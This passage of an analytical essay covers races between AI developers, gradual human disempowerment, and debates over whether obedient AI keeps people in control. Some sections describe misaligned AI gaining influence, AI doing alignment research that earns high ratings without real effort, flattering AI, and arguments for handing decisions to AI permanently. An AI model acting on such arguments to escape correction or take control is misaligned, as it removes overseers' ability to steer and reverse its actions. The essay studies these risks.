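Suppose a regulator imposes a 2-point fine on any firm that drops review. A firm that drops it then earns 2 against a careful rival (4 − 2) and 0 against a careless one (2 − 2), while a firm that keeps it still earns 3 and 1. Keeping review is now better whatever the rival does. Any fine above 1 would be enough if the regulator always collected it, but if the regulator caught only half of the offenders, a fine of 2 would average 1 and firms would be indifferent between keeping and dropping review. The fine also has to apply to both firms. If it applies to only one, that firm keeps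 review and earns 1 while its foreign rival drops review and earns 4, which is the problem Critch's stricter countries face.

Firms can sometimes manage without a regulator if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each keeps review until the other drops it, and after that neither ever keeps it again. Let *w* be the weight a firm gives to the next round compared with this one, so that the round after next counts for *w*². Keeping review for ever is worth

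3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*).

Dropping it now brings 4 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth

4 + 2*w* / (1 − *w*).

Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) shows that keeping review is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2*w*, or *w* ≥ ½. A firm that drops review gains 1 point in the current round and loses 1 point in every later round, so the choice depends on how much the firm cares about later rounds. Even when *w* is above ½, both firms will drop review if each expects the other to do so.

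The weight *w* reflects both a firm's patience and its chance of still being in the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar race between two AI companies, in which each round after the fourth has a one-in-five chance of being the last. If nothing else made the companies impatient, *w* would be 0.8 from then on, well above one half. But in that race, the unsafe choice advances a company by 1.5 steps and the safe choice by 1, and progress accumulates. After five rounds, a company that always chose the unsafe option is 2.5 steps ahead of one that never did. When leads last, cheating can bring more than a single round's gain.

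AI developers could fall below the threshold if they expect one release to decide who wins the market, because that raises the payoff for dropping review alone. If that payoff rises from 4 to 7, the required weight on the next release rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A company that may run out of money before the next release will also give that release little weight. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes pressure from investors who want to see progress every quarter, and from rivals' announcements that prompt companies to cut safety evaluations short.

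Secrecy has a similar effect. If a firm can drop review for two rounds before its rival finds out, cooperation requires *w*² ≥ ½, or a weight of at least about 0.71. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains how negotiators handled this problem with missiles. The Soviet SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, looked identical from the outside to the permitted SS-25, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI systems, and a rival or regulator can't tell how a model will behave by inspecting it. It is easier to check whether a company employs reviewers, but no easier to check whether they actually review anything.

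Cooperation is also harder to sustain among more developers. If each of ten developers has a 95% chance of being patient enough to cooperate, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten will be is only about 60%. Long contracts, legal liability and outside inspection would make cooperation easier to sustain by making later rounds worth more or cheating easier to detect. The pacing proposals that leading developers made in late 2026 would depend on such conditions.

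In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), competing firms automate more than they would if they decided together, even though every firm can see that automation takes income from workers who are also customers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one of ten firms saves 30 by replacing staff, and the lost spending of those staff reduces each firm's profit by 4. The firm that automated gains 26, but the ten firms together lose 10. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes a choice between phased and full automation with the same structure. If both companies in that scenario automate fully, they risk unrest and emergency bans, but the bans would come only after the damage was done.

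### Whether review disappears under pressure

Dropping review often doesn't make a firm more competitive, although the game's payoffs assume that it does. Klarna, for example, delegated too much, and competitive pressure led it to promise to rehire people. Competition corrects excessive delegation only when customers notice bad service and can go elsewhere. Benefit claimants can't go elsewhere, and a customer whom an AI has skilfully misled may never notice the bad service.

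Competition also does not always remove expensive checks. Large passenger aircraft carry two pilots even though automation does much of the flying, and an airline that dropped one to save a salary would be breaking the law. The rule holds because it binds every competitor and an inspector can count pilots. Critch notes that races to the top have happened as well as races to the bottom, and that industries differ. The game fits industries with such rules well if its payoffs include the fine for breaking them.

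The evidence from AI developers points more to review being weakened than to it being removed. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, links competitive pressure to shorter timelines for governance. It argues that oversight can lose influence even where a company's commitment is sincere, if the people responsible have no authority over what the company releases. Case studies can show how review weakens but not how often. A company could pass any simple test of whether it still has review and yet have very little, as Starbucks Korea did.

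Experts disagree about how hard the pressure is to resist. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 specialists. One anonymous participant expected market forces to push firms to release models even when the firms privately thought serious harm was probable. A participant also wrote that the industry could do "very easy things" to make the race less intense. If that is true, firms have more freedom to resist than the game implies, and their failure to act is partly a choice.

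The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences and to scrap an entire class of missiles, even though they had every reason to fear each other. Military competition ought to be the hardest kind to restrain, because a state that falls behind may not get a chance to catch up. Fujimoto and Benz count these treaties as evidence that rivals can reduce catastrophic risks together. They also point out that New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. AI, they add, is harder to negotiate over because private companies are developing it and it changes faster than diplomats can work.

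Militaries are also starting to use AI in command. The American strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed forces uses AI to analyse incoming information with growing speed and autonomy, and one of its five priorities is to integrate nuclear command and control. Its stated purpose is to help commanders decide faster, which leaves them in charge of the decision. This is evidence that militaries are delegating under competitive pressure, but not that one has abandoned human review because a rival did.

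Keeping a person in the process may not help much if competitive pressure has already determined what that person will do. Critch imagines two countries that deter each other by promising total retaliation. In one version, a detection system launches the weapons automatically, while in the other, officers watch the system's output under public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions, because the officers' orders leave them almost nothing to decide.

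## The view that obedient AI leaves people in charge

Several researchers read Critch's story of self-running firms and concluded that the AI systems in it must not be doing what their users want. They think that if developers can build AI that reliably does what its user wants, humanity as a whole will not lose control, though many people may lose a great deal. A reliable AI may be slower or more expensive than an unreliable one, a difference researchers call the alignment tax. The claim usually assumes that this tax is small, so that competition gives people little reason to use the unreliable kind.

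### Asking the AI what will go wrong

Suppose instead that the minister in charge of the benefits office consults an AI adviser before automating anything. The adviser tells her that the office will soon be unable to run without the new system, and suggests keeping enough trained caseworkers to prevent this. If she ignores the warning, she will still know that the office is becoming dependent on the system.

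Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the general version of this argument to Kulveit and his co-authors in 2025. He argued that people will ask AI where each way of running an institution is likely to lead, and if it predicts that everyone will lose power, they will choose another way. He accepts that advice might not be enough when many parties have to act together, but he finds it hard to believe that powerful people would have good advisers and never ask them about this. His argument doesn't require leaders to be public-spirited, because a board member who learns that a new structure will take away her power has a selfish reason to vote against it.

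Greenblatt was building on two 2021 replies to Critch. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued that if each owner had an aligned AI, they could ask their AIs to design successors that were better at cooperating. An AI would have reason to become more cooperative if it saw even a small chance that the others would do the same. Christiano asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain to its board where things were heading. He also pointed out that competition may force every firm to invest as efficiently as it can without determining what the owners do with the proceeds.

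Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, found this persuasive at first but later came to partly doubt it. He suspects that an AI serving people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack, an idea he calls the law of conservation of wisdom. Hugo Chávez could have asked the best economists in the world about price controls in Venezuela, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American officials outlawed some testing for the virus. Byrnes doubts that AI advisers would have prevented this, because nobody would have asked them whether to outlaw tests. Junior officials would have asked what the standard procedure was, senior officials would have asked how to avoid embarrassment, and an obedient AI could have answered both questions well.

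Byrnes also thinks Christiano is too quick to treat a terrible outcome as proof that the AI was misaligned. The same person can want incompatible things. An investor may want a secure old age but not want to hear that her plan is reckless. If her AI respects the second wish, it has followed her preferences even if she ends up poor. Developers could instead build AI that prioritizes the wishes people would endorse on reflection. But such an AI would change its users' minds by design, and the wisdom would come from its developers, so it would be odd to say the users had stayed in control.

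One commenter replied that it is enough for some people to listen. If only 1% of people use AI advice properly, human influence over the future might shrink a hundredfold, an enormous but not total loss. This argument holds for activities like investment, where one person can do well while others do badly. Byrnes answered that it doesn't hold for a treaty. If half of the relevant leaders let their AI negotiate an end to a race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues.

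Duvenaud, speaking to 80,000 Hours in January 2026, called AI advice "the biggest reason for hope" but gave two reasons it might not be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they may have before the First World War. Governments also may not let citizens have AI that is fully on their side. Almost everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help people build bombs, but a government might also object to AI that is very good at organising protests. Duvenaud thinks officials could end up with AI that does whatever they say, while everyone else gets "hobbled civilian versions". Kulveit imagines one of these civilian versions telling a citizen that she is losing her influence and that only massive reform of the government would help. It then declines to advise her on anything that might destabilise the government and offers mental-health tips.

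Kulveit imagines an AI that obeys its developer and the state. The advice argument therefore holds only if enough people have AI that obeys them on the subjects where someone more powerful would prefer that it didn't.

### Copying a rival's strategy

A second argument, which doesn't depend on anyone heeding a warning, comes from Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes prove that she is at no disadvantage because she can use any winning strategy her opponent could. The assumption is that whatever a misaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources and aligned AI could do something comparable and gain about as much.

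Suppose a misaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and people hold the other 99%, split equally among 99 groups. Each group has an AI as capable as the misaligned one. If the misaligned AI builds robot factories, buys land or lobbies, each group can do the same. By symmetry, no group should expect to end up with less than the misaligned AI, so people together should expect to keep about 99% of the influence. The groups don't need a treaty for this, because each is only looking after itself.

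The symmetry fails if people use their resources differently. Christiano gives the example of people caring about things other than the distant future. If an AI with 1% of the resources devotes all of them to gaining influence, while people devote only a tenth of their 99%, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. He regards this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might reverse by taxing savers.

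A commenter raised a more awkward problem with copying a rival's strategy, which is that the best strategy may be too complicated for a person to understand. An AI that follows her wishes closely will tend to avoid actions she can't evaluate. If she tells it to go ahead anyway, she may keep her share of the resources but can no longer check what the AI is doing with them, and that oversight is half of what the disagreement is about.

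Speed creates similar pressure. A defender of the original paper imagined two teams of people and AI. Only the more powerful team survives the week. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. Team A survives, but its people are no longer in power.

Greenblatt thought the assumption that the winner takes everything within a week biased the model. In his version, company B wants its people to keep control and company A doesn't care. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, so it would normally win half the time. If B spends a month making its AI safe, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If the hurried safety work succeeds half the time, B's people end up in control one time in six. That is a third of B's original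 chance of winning, even with the winner still taking everything, but Greenblatt regards the drop as a one-time loss.

The two sides disagree about whether the alignment tax recurs. If keeping people in charge shrinks a company by 10% relative to a rival, and this happens only once, the company stays at 90% of its relative size. If it happens every year, the company is down to 12% after 20 years. Greenblatt expects the tax to apply only once, because people can pass their goals to a trustworthy AI and then let it move as fast as anyone else's. His critics expect that checking whether an AI is trustworthy will stay expensive, and that companies willing to skip the checks will keep winning.

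### Owners, consumers and office-holders

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asked how the people at the top would lose control of the economy, culture and the state in turn. He wrote the notes after spending a couple of days on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, and called them very rough.

He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but if AI systems aren't paid, all income goes to the humans who own the machines. If AI systems are paid, developers can quickly build more of them, so competition should push their wages down to roughly the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments can tax anything they earn above that. An owner can also stay competitive without giving up her property, by telling her AI to make as much money as possible and never interfering.

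Kulveit replied that ownership of this kind depends heavily on the state, which enforces property rights and collects taxes. Davidson asked why it would depend on the state any more than it does today. Another participant answered on Kulveit's behalf that someone who loses her savings can live on her wages, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. He added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers. Someone else pointed out that the same laws would also prevent most AI systems from investing. Davidson concluded that such rules favour the few people who are allowed to invest.

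The argument about AI wages is weaker, because the same reasoning would imply that companies never grow. Competition pushes companies' revenue down towards their costs, but some still earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and build lasting advantages. Davidson conceded that AI systems might also blur the line between running a business and consuming for themselves, which would make their income hard to tax.

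He also suggested a way to make workers less dependent on an annual payment from the state. The government could tax AI, give everyone a lump sum, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would still need courts willing to protect their capital, but a government usually finds it harder to confiscate property than to trim a benefit.

Davidson argues that in culture, AI may supply most of the films, songs and arguments, but people with money decide which to pay for. He thinks some people will fall for content that exploits their weaknesses, but they will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who are flourishing.

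Kulveit objects that this view, like most economics, takes people's preferences as given. Culture creates many of those preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture strongly influences what consumers want. His example is anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter, and through it what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people posting. Davidson replied that people will own the AI that makes culture, but that may not help much, since shareholders in a clickbait company will want it to produce whatever gets the most clicks. Duvenaud makes the same point about video creators who know that short clips waste their viewers' time. Giving each creator an obedient AI would only make the clips better, because the market would still reward short clips.

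One commenter was more hopeful about persuasion. Courtiers of Louis XVI read Voltaire, the commenter argued, even though he undermined their position, because very few people were as witty and hardly any of them sided with the aristocracy. AI could make witty writing abundant. If people sympathetic to human control paid for only 1% of the AI producing content, their material might still be about as entertaining as everyone else's, and readers could choose what they found more appealing. This seems right about entertainment, but it is a weaker answer to Kulveit, since what readers find appealing may itself have changed.

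Davidson accepts that governments could stop caring about citizens whose work they don't need, but he doesn't see how this would disempower the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies. In his view, truthful, extremely capable AI assistants would warn these people, who would be few enough to negotiate with one another repeatedly. Even if war or competition continued for a while, they could wait it out in a bunker and then take charge of whatever their AI had accumulated.

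### Aligned to whom?

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in a few people's hands. He thinks everyone could lose control even if researchers solved alignment, but he guesses, from an impression rather than a model, that this is ten times less likely than either alternative. Krueger objected that the comparison is also the wrong test, since a danger can be worth working on even if it is less likely than the worst alternatives. Davidson agreed and qualified his summary.

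Kulveit's answer depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI carries out what all of humanity would want on reflection, he agrees that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, he thinks everyone could still lose control. A government's AI could satisfy the second definition by serving the government as an institution, and the officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. Kulveit says that aligning the AI to a particular person instead, such as the president, would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that change.

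Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. Greenblatt similarly doubts that leaders would hand an organisation to an AI that served the organisation's mission instead of them, because they would so obviously lose power. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that people already know little about what they own. He knew very little about what the companies he held shares in were doing, and suspected that many chief executives didn't understand most of what happened in their own companies. But his shares presumably still paid him, as a critic more or less pointed out, and companies that few shareholders understand have mostly kept serving shareholders' interests.

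Krueger described why leaders might knowingly give up control. A leader could accept a deal that makes her rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which her AI takes over her domain and does as it pleases. Once some leaders accept, the rest face pressure to do the same, because they need power now to have any later. Even leaders who want to refuse together may fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating.

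Davidson said this story still involves misalignment, since the leader could have chosen a successor that represented her wishes. Krueger disagreed. But if faithful successors cost little, she seems to have no reason to choose one that will do as it pleases, unless she doesn't care what happens after her. Krueger says he mainly expects reliable AI to be much less capable or more expensive than the alternative, so that competition keeps people from using it even after researchers know how to build it. Their dispute is therefore partly about the size of the alignment tax (the capability and money given up to make AI reliable), not only about definitions. Nobody can yet measure that tax for systems this capable.

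*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective. The clickbait market is a modest example. Aligning each AI therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for everyone, but Davidson and Greenblatt don't deny that. They claim that somebody would still be able to change the result.

The dispute is also about whether control by a few people counts as human control. Greenblatt thinks a few people could stay in charge and keep everyone else alive at little cost, since feeding the whole world takes about 1% of today's economic output. A commenter objected that living as comfortably as people do now takes closer to all of it. That share would still fall as the economy grew. The commenter eventually summed up Greenblatt's position as most people losing control and some keeping it, and didn't find this reassuring. Greenblatt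 hadn't expected the typical person to be reassured by it.

The critics concede a good deal about what happens to most people. Davidson even thinks the gradual process could concentrate power without anyone plotting to seize it, if elites let markets and competition run. He and Greenblatt classify this as a different danger because it has other remedies, such as preventing coups and spreading ownership. One of Kulveit's co-authors doubts the line is so clear, and asks whether starting a company or a political party is a power grab. Someone who has lost her job, her vote's influence and any say over AI will probably care less about the classification, but the distinction matters a great deal for whether the loss can be reversed, because people can petition, bribe, frighten or overthrow a human ruler, and the ruler may change her mind.

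Davidson's case is strongest on the narrower question of whether the last few people in control would lose it too. They would have more to lose than anyone else, and they would have the best advice available. Anyone who argues that they would be disempowered has to explain why they couldn't change their AI's goals or didn't want to, and Kulveit's replies don't yet do this in detail.

### Whether partial alignment would last

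The best candidate for a story in which people lose control without AI ever seeking power is close to Christiano's scenario of measurable targets, but with somewhat better-aligned AI. People who rely on the AI under competitive pressure gradually stop getting what they want. Davidson considered this distinct from ordinary AI takeover and worth some attention.

He doubts that the in-between state, in which AI is slightly unreliable, would last for decades. Over the years that a gradual process takes, people would have millions of superhuman AI researchers working on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If the researchers were aligned enough to make progress, they would build better-aligned successors, which would make more progress. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that rebels.

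Davidson allows for an exception in which AI's work on alignment is rated highly even though the AI isn't trying to solve the problem. Because the AI doesn't hide this, people would probably notice, but they might not be able to fix it. Some who share Kulveit's outlook add that AI's abilities may be uneven, because companies will train it for what sells, and that may not include research into slow failures of whole societies. AI could also look perfectly aligned for years because its faults appear only over longer periods.

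In his exchange with Christiano, Critch warned against treating a number close to 1 as 1. If an AI makes an acceptable decision 99.99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes 10,000 decisions without a bad one is about 37%, and for a million decisions it is practically zero. Most bad decisions do little harm, and people can correct many of them, so this doesn't make disaster likely. But even if "aligned" fairly describes a system on any ordinary day, it can be a poor guide to the results of years of unsupervised work.

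Davidson also tried to argue against his own view by supposing that researchers had solved alignment completely. Even then, customers might prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Developers might stop selling truthful AI because it makes them look bad, and then fool themselves about having done so. No AI would then warn of an approaching catastrophe. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely on a large scale. AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. A company's own staff would also want honest answers, even if its customers didn't.

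### Whether to hand over control on purpose

So far both sides have mostly assumed that people should aim to keep control. Davidson thinks this is a mistake if AI is well aligned. In Davidson's view, people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and letting them make major decisions may eventually look like letting a ten-year-old make them. An aligned AI could make better decisions and still bring about what people want, so refusing to hand control to it could be a grave error.

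"Control" here can mean the power to get an outcome or the power to direct the system that produces it. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient under anaesthetic doesn't supervise her surgeon, but she keeps practical control because she chose the operation and can change doctors afterwards. Permanent delegation wouldn't leave people in practical control, even if it went well, because nobody could change the arrangement if it stopped going well.

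Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger and former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, goes further than Davidson. He thinks handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future, and that locking in today's human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale. He would rather build AI that people trust to do moral philosophy. He has discussed handovers ranging from elected AI representatives to one that happens by default as people lose influence. Someone who shares his view could accept all of Kulveit's predictions and still welcome the result, provided the AI in charge reasoned well about ethics. That judgement about what would be good doesn't settle whether people would have lost control.

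Reversibility also matters. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models what happens to aligned AI after people stop controlling it. People can favour aligned systems while they are in control. Afterwards, the systems that are better at reproducing spread, and the least aligned type present eventually takes over unless alignment still gives systems a reproductive advantage. Alignment declines faster when there are more AI generations per human generation.

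Suppose, using invented numbers, that aligned systems start out 99 times as common as self-directed ones, and that the ratio falls by 2% with each AI generation. If a new generation appears every year, about 98% of systems are still aligned after 30 years. If one appears every month, only about 6% are. This assumes that self-directed systems reproduce better. Aligned systems might prevent that by policing the others or copying their strategies.

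In the model, alignment can also last if people keep rewarding it. They would have to be able to tell which systems are aligned and direct repairs and other benefits to them. If they can do this by the time they give up control, selection favours alignment from then on. A society that planned to hand over its decisions would therefore need to keep some resources that were still useful to AI systems, and enough understanding to identify the aligned ones.

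## The view that societies resist and redirect technology

The arguments so far mostly concern what owners, officials and AI systems will do, while everyone else loses work, receives payments or fails to notice what is happening. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that real populations have rarely been so passive. He criticises two accounts of slow catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights building up until society collapses.

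### What the drift scenarios leave out

Jedlička mainly objects that in both accounts each harm makes the next one worse. He thinks they ignore negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a response that reduces it. For instance, job losses might lead voters to demand limits on automation, and those limits would slow the job losses. He also says both accounts treat people as onlookers and assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere.

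The complaint about onlookers fits the original paper on gradual disempowerment better than what its authors have said since. Jedlička notes that the paper barely discusses revolt and expects AI-assisted security forces to contain it. Duvenaud, one of its authors, has since predicted constant protest by people who lose their jobs, though he doesn't expect them to win. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether resistance would work than about whether people would resist.

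Jedlička instead proposes social mechanisms that could change the course of events. One is interpretation, since people act on what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management will still demand limits on AI. A prediction can also be self-defeating, because people who expect to lose control of AI may stop the development that would have caused that loss.

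Beliefs matter more once people organise around them. Jedlička's example is Karl Marx, whose analysis of workers and capitalists gave political movements a programme and their opponents something to organise against. With AI, he imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy. He sees early signs of resistance in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and union bargaining, but he admits the protests are still too small to halt the spread of AI. The loyalists are also a problem for his argument, because if dependence on AI creates a large, well-funded group that wants more of it, mobilisation could speed up the drift.

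Jedlička expects results to differ between political systems. He thinks the European Union's labour protections and welfare states may help it absorb job losses, while China's Communist Party can intervene directly in how companies deploy AI. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. One country could therefore lose control while another kept it, which would make a "global and permanent" loss less likely. But tight party control would leave power with a few people, and Critch and Dafoe would reply that countries that hold back lose out to competitors. Jedlička himself refers to ongoing AI arms races, which lends that reply some support.

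His last mechanism is psychological. Reactance theory, which Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, predicts that people who feel a freedom is under threat will try to restore it. An AI that watches people or tells them what to do could therefore provoke a backlash. Attachment could have the opposite effect, since people who grow up with robot companions may defend them. In a study by Nozawa and colleagues that Jedlička cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and treated them as a source of security while separated from their mothers.

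Jedlička doesn't say which reaction will prevail, and he presents his framework as a way to widen the range of plausible futures, not as a complete predictive model. Reactance also seems weakest where AI follows instructions most closely. A claimant whom the automated benefits office turns down may feel that she has lost something, but the officials probably won't, because they get exactly the service they asked for.

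### The open door

Jedlička uses a metaphor from the military historian Alex Roland to show that people can refuse a technology. Technology opens a door, and people decide whether to go through it. Roland's *War and Technology* (2009) credits the metaphor to Lynn White, a historian of the Middle Ages. White had argued that the stirrup, which reached Europe in about the eighth century, let an armoured rider put his weight behind a lance. The Frankish ruler Charles Martel took church land to support a class of such riders, and in White's account feudalism grew out of this arrangement. White called the stirrup a "catalyst", which critics overlooked when they accused him of claiming that it had caused feudalism. Other societies could have the stirrup and develop quite differently.

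Roland adds that people make a choice at the invention stage too. Somebody has to develop the technology, and may do so because somebody else is paying for it. People also decide how to use a technology once it exists. Between the world wars, Britain and the United States, which were protected by the sea, developed long-range bombers, while the main continental powers concentrated on fighters.

Dafoe was answering this metaphor when he said that competition forces people through the door, and some of Roland's history supports Dafoe. After chariots appeared in the Near East in the eighteenth century BCE, states either adopted them or stopped competing in wars with other states. The Egyptians and Hittites committed an estimated 5,000 chariots to the battle of Kadesh in 1275 BCE. Within a century the chariot had lost its dominance, for reasons that historians still dispute, but for roughly five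 centuries a state that wanted to fight its neighbours had little choice about using it.

Roland also warns that the people and organisations around a technology can form a self-sustaining system, which may produce outcomes that they would not have chosen and that do not serve their interests. He blames politics and economics for this, not the technology. Kulveit and colleagues could agree, because their argument doesn't require technology to have a direction of its own. According to Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, historians who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally see them as social products that democracies can control. People still have to exercise that control.

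### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will have plenty of time to resist and redirect AI. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

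Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into several stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and jobs, organisations and laws then adapt more slowly. A laboratory may train a better diagnostic model in months, but someone still has to build it into a product, satisfy regulators, teach doctors to use it and settle who is liable for its mistakes. Because there is a limit to how fast each stage can happen, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects on the economy and society to take decades.

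These delays also give people a way to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. A hospital can refuse to buy the diagnostic model, a regulator can restrict it, and a court can make careless use expensive. An AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control largely by supervising AI, and they think this supervision will take up a growing share of most jobs.

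They argue that people confuse access to AI with real use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Even an obvious need to modernise may not be enough to make people adopt new technology, since air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century systems.

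AI has since advanced quickly in the area where Narayanan and Kapoor said they were most likely to be wrong. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI and progress accelerates. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research, so that assessment is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds, but they argue in the main text that obstacles outside the laboratory would remain.

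Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, that the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He took that possibility seriously but did not expect any laboratory achievement to suddenly put everyone out of work. He was still making the case in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

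The prediction of slow economic effects has held up better. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs. American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed easy to automate. Unemployment was still low at the end of the year. Models had improved enormously since the essay appeared, and the economy had changed much less, as the essay predicted. But a year and a half is too short to test a claim about decades, especially if AI is now speeding up its own development.

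The newsletter also limits the argument about speed to the labour market. A criminal who uses AI to attack a computer network doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. Neither does a new company that builds its business around AI, since it has no staff to retrain. If such companies do well, their older rivals will face the kind of pressure Critch described.

Even if adoption takes decades, people could still lose control, and the process Kulveit and colleagues describe is itself gradual. The benefits office had its best chance to steer when it was deciding whether to deploy the system, and it went ahead. A slower rollout would have given claimants more time to object, but experienced caseworkers would also have retired one by one without anyone learning their job.

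Institutions that are slow to adopt AI can also be slow to protect people. A ministry that takes 20 years to adopt AI, for example, may take just as long to notice how its contractors are using it. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and they blame sclerosis in the American federal government for its failure to do so.

### The Luddites and the screenwriters

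In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as the Luddites broke into workshops and mills and smashed the machines that threatened their wages and trades. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of troops into the textile districts. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, and employers kept mechanising. Jedlička uses the Luddites to show that disruptive technology provokes organised resistance, but concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

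The Luddites had little to bargain with. Mill-owners needed workers, but the new machines let them hire cheaper and less skilled ones. Unions were illegal, and most working men could not vote. The Luddites could destroy property at night and rely on their neighbours not to inform on them, which frightened employers until enough soldiers arrived.

Hollywood's writers did much better. In May 2023, about 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike over pay, staffing and AI. After 148 days they won a three-year contract under which a studio can't require a writer to use AI and has to tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. AI-generated text doesn't count as source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The contract changed how one industry could use AI, which is the kind of control at the deployment stage that Narayanan and Kapoor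 have in mind. It didn't stop anyone from developing AI, and it left the dispute over training AI on writers' scripts unresolved.

The writers could win this because the studios needed new scripts and AI couldn't yet write a usable series without human writers. Strikes were legal, and when the actors also walked out that July, most of the remaining scripted production stopped. The studios also had a legal reason to want human writers, since American copyright law doesn't protect work made entirely by a machine.

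Better AI would weaken most of this leverage. Once a model can write a good series, a writers' strike no longer stops production. The copyright rule would still give human authorship some value however capable models became, but the studios could lobby to change the law.

### Striking before the leverage is gone

People who worry about drift can therefore accept everything Jedlička says about past resistance and still expect resistance to fail in future, because withholding labour may no longer work if AI can replace it.

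Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that starts before a technological singularity, the threshold beyond which AI transforms itself and the world very quickly. It starts earlier because people expect that threshold and act as though it were already close. They could then fight over AI while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation.

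How well this works depends on timing. Suppose a strike at a company would stop 90% of output today, and AI takes over a fifth of the remaining human work each year. A strike would stop 46% of output after three years, 29% after five and 10% after ten. If the managers give in only to a strike that stops at least 30%, the staff have a little under five years to win. By the end of the fourth year, AI would have taken over 59% of today's human work, so the staff would almost certainly have noticed what was happening.

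That supports Jedlička, but less strongly if the company shrinks by not replacing people who leave. Nobody is dismissed, and the people it would once have hired can't strike because they don't work there. An early victory may not last either. If the staff win a three-year contract in year three, it comes up for renewal in year six, when a strike would stop only 24% of output. They would do better to use their early strength to win something that doesn't depend on another strike, such as a law or a share in the company.

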